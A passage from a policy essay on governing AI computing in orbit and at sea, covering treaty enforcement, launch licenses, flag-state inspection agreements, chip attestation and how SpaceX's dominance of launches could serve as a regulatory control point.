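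The proposal relies on intelligence agencies, police, supply records, electricity monitoring and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Under it, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a state that tries to build superintelligence, and would escalate to disrupting the project if necessary. The proposal acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for this. A haven would have much less room to operate under such a treaty than it has today, because its flag state would face both major AI powers at once. Without those two powers, even a well-drafted rule about ships and satellites would leave out most of the world's advanced computing.

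### Launch licenses, registries and chips that report on themselves

Officials can most easily inspect an orbital data center before launch. As a condition of a launch license, they could count the chips, check that the operator can switch them off remotely, and record who may give commands. The license could also require the operator to report any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing. The FAA might add a chip count to its payload review, but Congress would probably have to authorize detailed conditions on computing that last after launch. The duty of supervision in the Outer Space Treaty would support such conditions.

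Someone would also have to enforce the conditions. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) criticizes how American oversight is split among several agencies and proposes a joint task force. Another Lowy Institute article recommends that operators publish how many satellites they have, their orbits and the ground stations they depend on. This would help other countries judge collision risks and find possible ways to interrupt the service, but it would reveal little about AI unless operators also disclosed their chips and largest customers.

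States that register ships could agree in advance to let other states inspect those ships. The United States already has such agreements with Panama, Liberia and other flag states for ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Liberia's agreement, signed in 2004, lets American forces board if Liberia doesn't answer a request within two hours. A similar agreement for computing ships would preserve the flag state's authority while removing most of the delay. Flag states would have to agree that some AI training was dangerous enough to justify inspections, and an operator could still register its ship in a state that hadn't signed.

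Sharma proposes building compliance into the hardware, with tamper-resistant programs that prove what a satellite is doing. *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar system for managing ordinary workloads, in which software would check each job against machine-readable legal rules, such as which countries its data may enter, and keep a log that reveals tampering. This could stop an honest company from breaking the law by accident, but a dishonest one might load false rules or run its jobs outside the system.

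A more reliable version would have the chip sign a report of the software it is running, using a key that its owner can't extract. Scher and colleagues consider this technology immature and warn that owners of chips in unknown locations could defeat it, for example by refusing to update the firmware.

Chips in orbit might be easier to trust than chips in an uninspected warehouse if inspectors sealed and tested the hardware before launch. On land or at sea, an owner can open a server and attack its protections with laboratory tools. Once a satellite is in orbit, neither inspectors nor the owner can touch it, so the owner could attack the hardware only by sending new software or commands. This method would depend on a security design that nobody has yet proven against a determined government.

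### Whether concentrated launch makes orbit easier to govern

Data centers on land are spread across more than a hundred countries, but most active satellites belong to SpaceX, which launches them from one country, according to Legal Theory Blog. Forethought considers Starship the only near-term route to large-scale orbital computing and puts competitors three to five years behind. China doesn't expect to fly its comparable rocket, the Long March 9, until 2030 at the earliest. Tokos notes that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon, already use SpaceX rockets.

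Launches give the United States a control point that it lacks on land. Officials at a few launch sites could count every chip bound for orbit on an American rocket. Forethought estimates that even at the ceiling of 145 launches a year, Starship could carry only about 0.5 gigawatts of computing into orbit annually, and regulators could require inspections before raising that ceiling. A small state that wanted to host an orbital haven would have to buy launches from a company whose government could block them.

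The control is weaker against small projects. SpaceX's Falcon 9 flew about 165 times in 2025, and twenty flights could lift about 480 satellites the size of the V2 mini. China could also launch several hundred computing satellites on its existing rockets, without waiting for the Long March 9, and a project at sea would not need a rocket.

Concentration also gives a great deal of power to SpaceX, which has owned an AI lab since it acquired xAI. It would launch computers for competitors while building its own, and it could gain from rules that delayed everyone else. Forethought lists this concentration of power among the risks of orbital computing. The US government relies on SpaceX for launches, so it might hesitate to punish the company for breaking a condition. Regulators would need inspectors who had access to SpaceX's satellites as well as its customers', and who did not rely on the company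 to report on itself.

Other governments would still have to trust the United States to apply the rules to American companies. China has no reason to accept limits on its satellites in return for American inspections it cannot check. The two countries could let each other's inspectors watch the chips being loaded before launch, which would be less intrusive than opening every data center on land to inspection.
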